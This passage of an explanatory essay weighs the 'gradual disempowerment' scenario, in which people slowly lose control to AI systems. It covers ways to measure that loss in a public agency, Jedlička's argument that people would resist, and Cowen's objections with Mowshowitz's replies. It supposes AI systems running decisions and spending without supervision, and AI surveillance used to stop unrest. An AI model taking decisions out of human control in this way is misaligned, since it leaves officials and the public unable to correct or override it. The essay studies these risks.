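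Officials would know that they had lost their jobs, and claimants would know that they could not reach a person. But the public might not notice when the director could no longer change how the agency worked. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring what share of major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much those systems spend without supervision. For a public agency, the standard in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* leads to more practical questions. Can the director change who qualifies for benefits and see the change take effect? Can a claimant get a decision overturned? Could the agency switch to another system, or back to human staff, without stopping payments?

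How often officials approve an AI's recommendations would be less informative. Officials might approve 99% because they have stopped reading them or because 99% are right. An auditor could tell the difference by adding some deliberately wrong recommendations and counting how many the officials catch.

### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026) gives the most detailed criticism of the whole scenario in *Why do we need social singularity?*. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways a loss of influence could reinforce itself, but hardly any in which it would provoke resistance. History gives little reason to expect people to be so passive. English farm workers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s, two decades after the Luddites, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to demand rules on AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may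 be better at organizing than textile workers were.

Jedlička adds that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. A bank can fail because its customers believe it will, and a forecast of disempowerment might prove wrong because it frightens people into preventing it. He uses the term "social singularity" for the point when society changes course because it expects a technological breakthrough, perhaps before the breakthrough arrives. He also doubts that the process would be the same everywhere. Europe's labour protections, the Chinese Communist Party's control of the economy and the United States' lighter regulation would probably lead to different results.

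This is a serious objection, because the case for gradual disempowerment rests largely on incentives, and people who are losing income and influence have a strong incentive to resist. But resistance often fails. Jedlička expects people whose livelihoods depend on AI companies to form a powerful bloc defending those companies, and he accepts that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI surveillance might let a government stop unrest before it grows. Differences between countries would protect people only where a cautious country could withstand competition from less cautious ones. Jedlička does not say when resistance would succeed, so his argument makes disempowerment less certain but does not show that people would keep control.

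The economist Tyler Cowen raised two other objections, which Mowshowitz quotes and answers. Cowen asked when humans were ever in control. He also thought it unlikely that AI systems in rival countries would join forces against people, and expected them to check each other instead. Mowshowitz replies that people could lose their influence without any conspiracy, and that competition between AI systems would not make people necessary to the economy again. Cowen's point about rivalry is a better answer to the fear that one AI system will seize power than to the fear that people will slowly lose influence.

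People might also ask AI systems how to stay in control. Mowshowitz thinks this could work if the systems were trustworthy, though he worries that governments and companies would take irreversible steps before anyone asked. Good advice would not be enough in a situation like the one in *The AI Layoff Trap*, where every firm foresees the outcome and automates anyway. The advice would have to reach a government still able and willing to change the rules for all firms.
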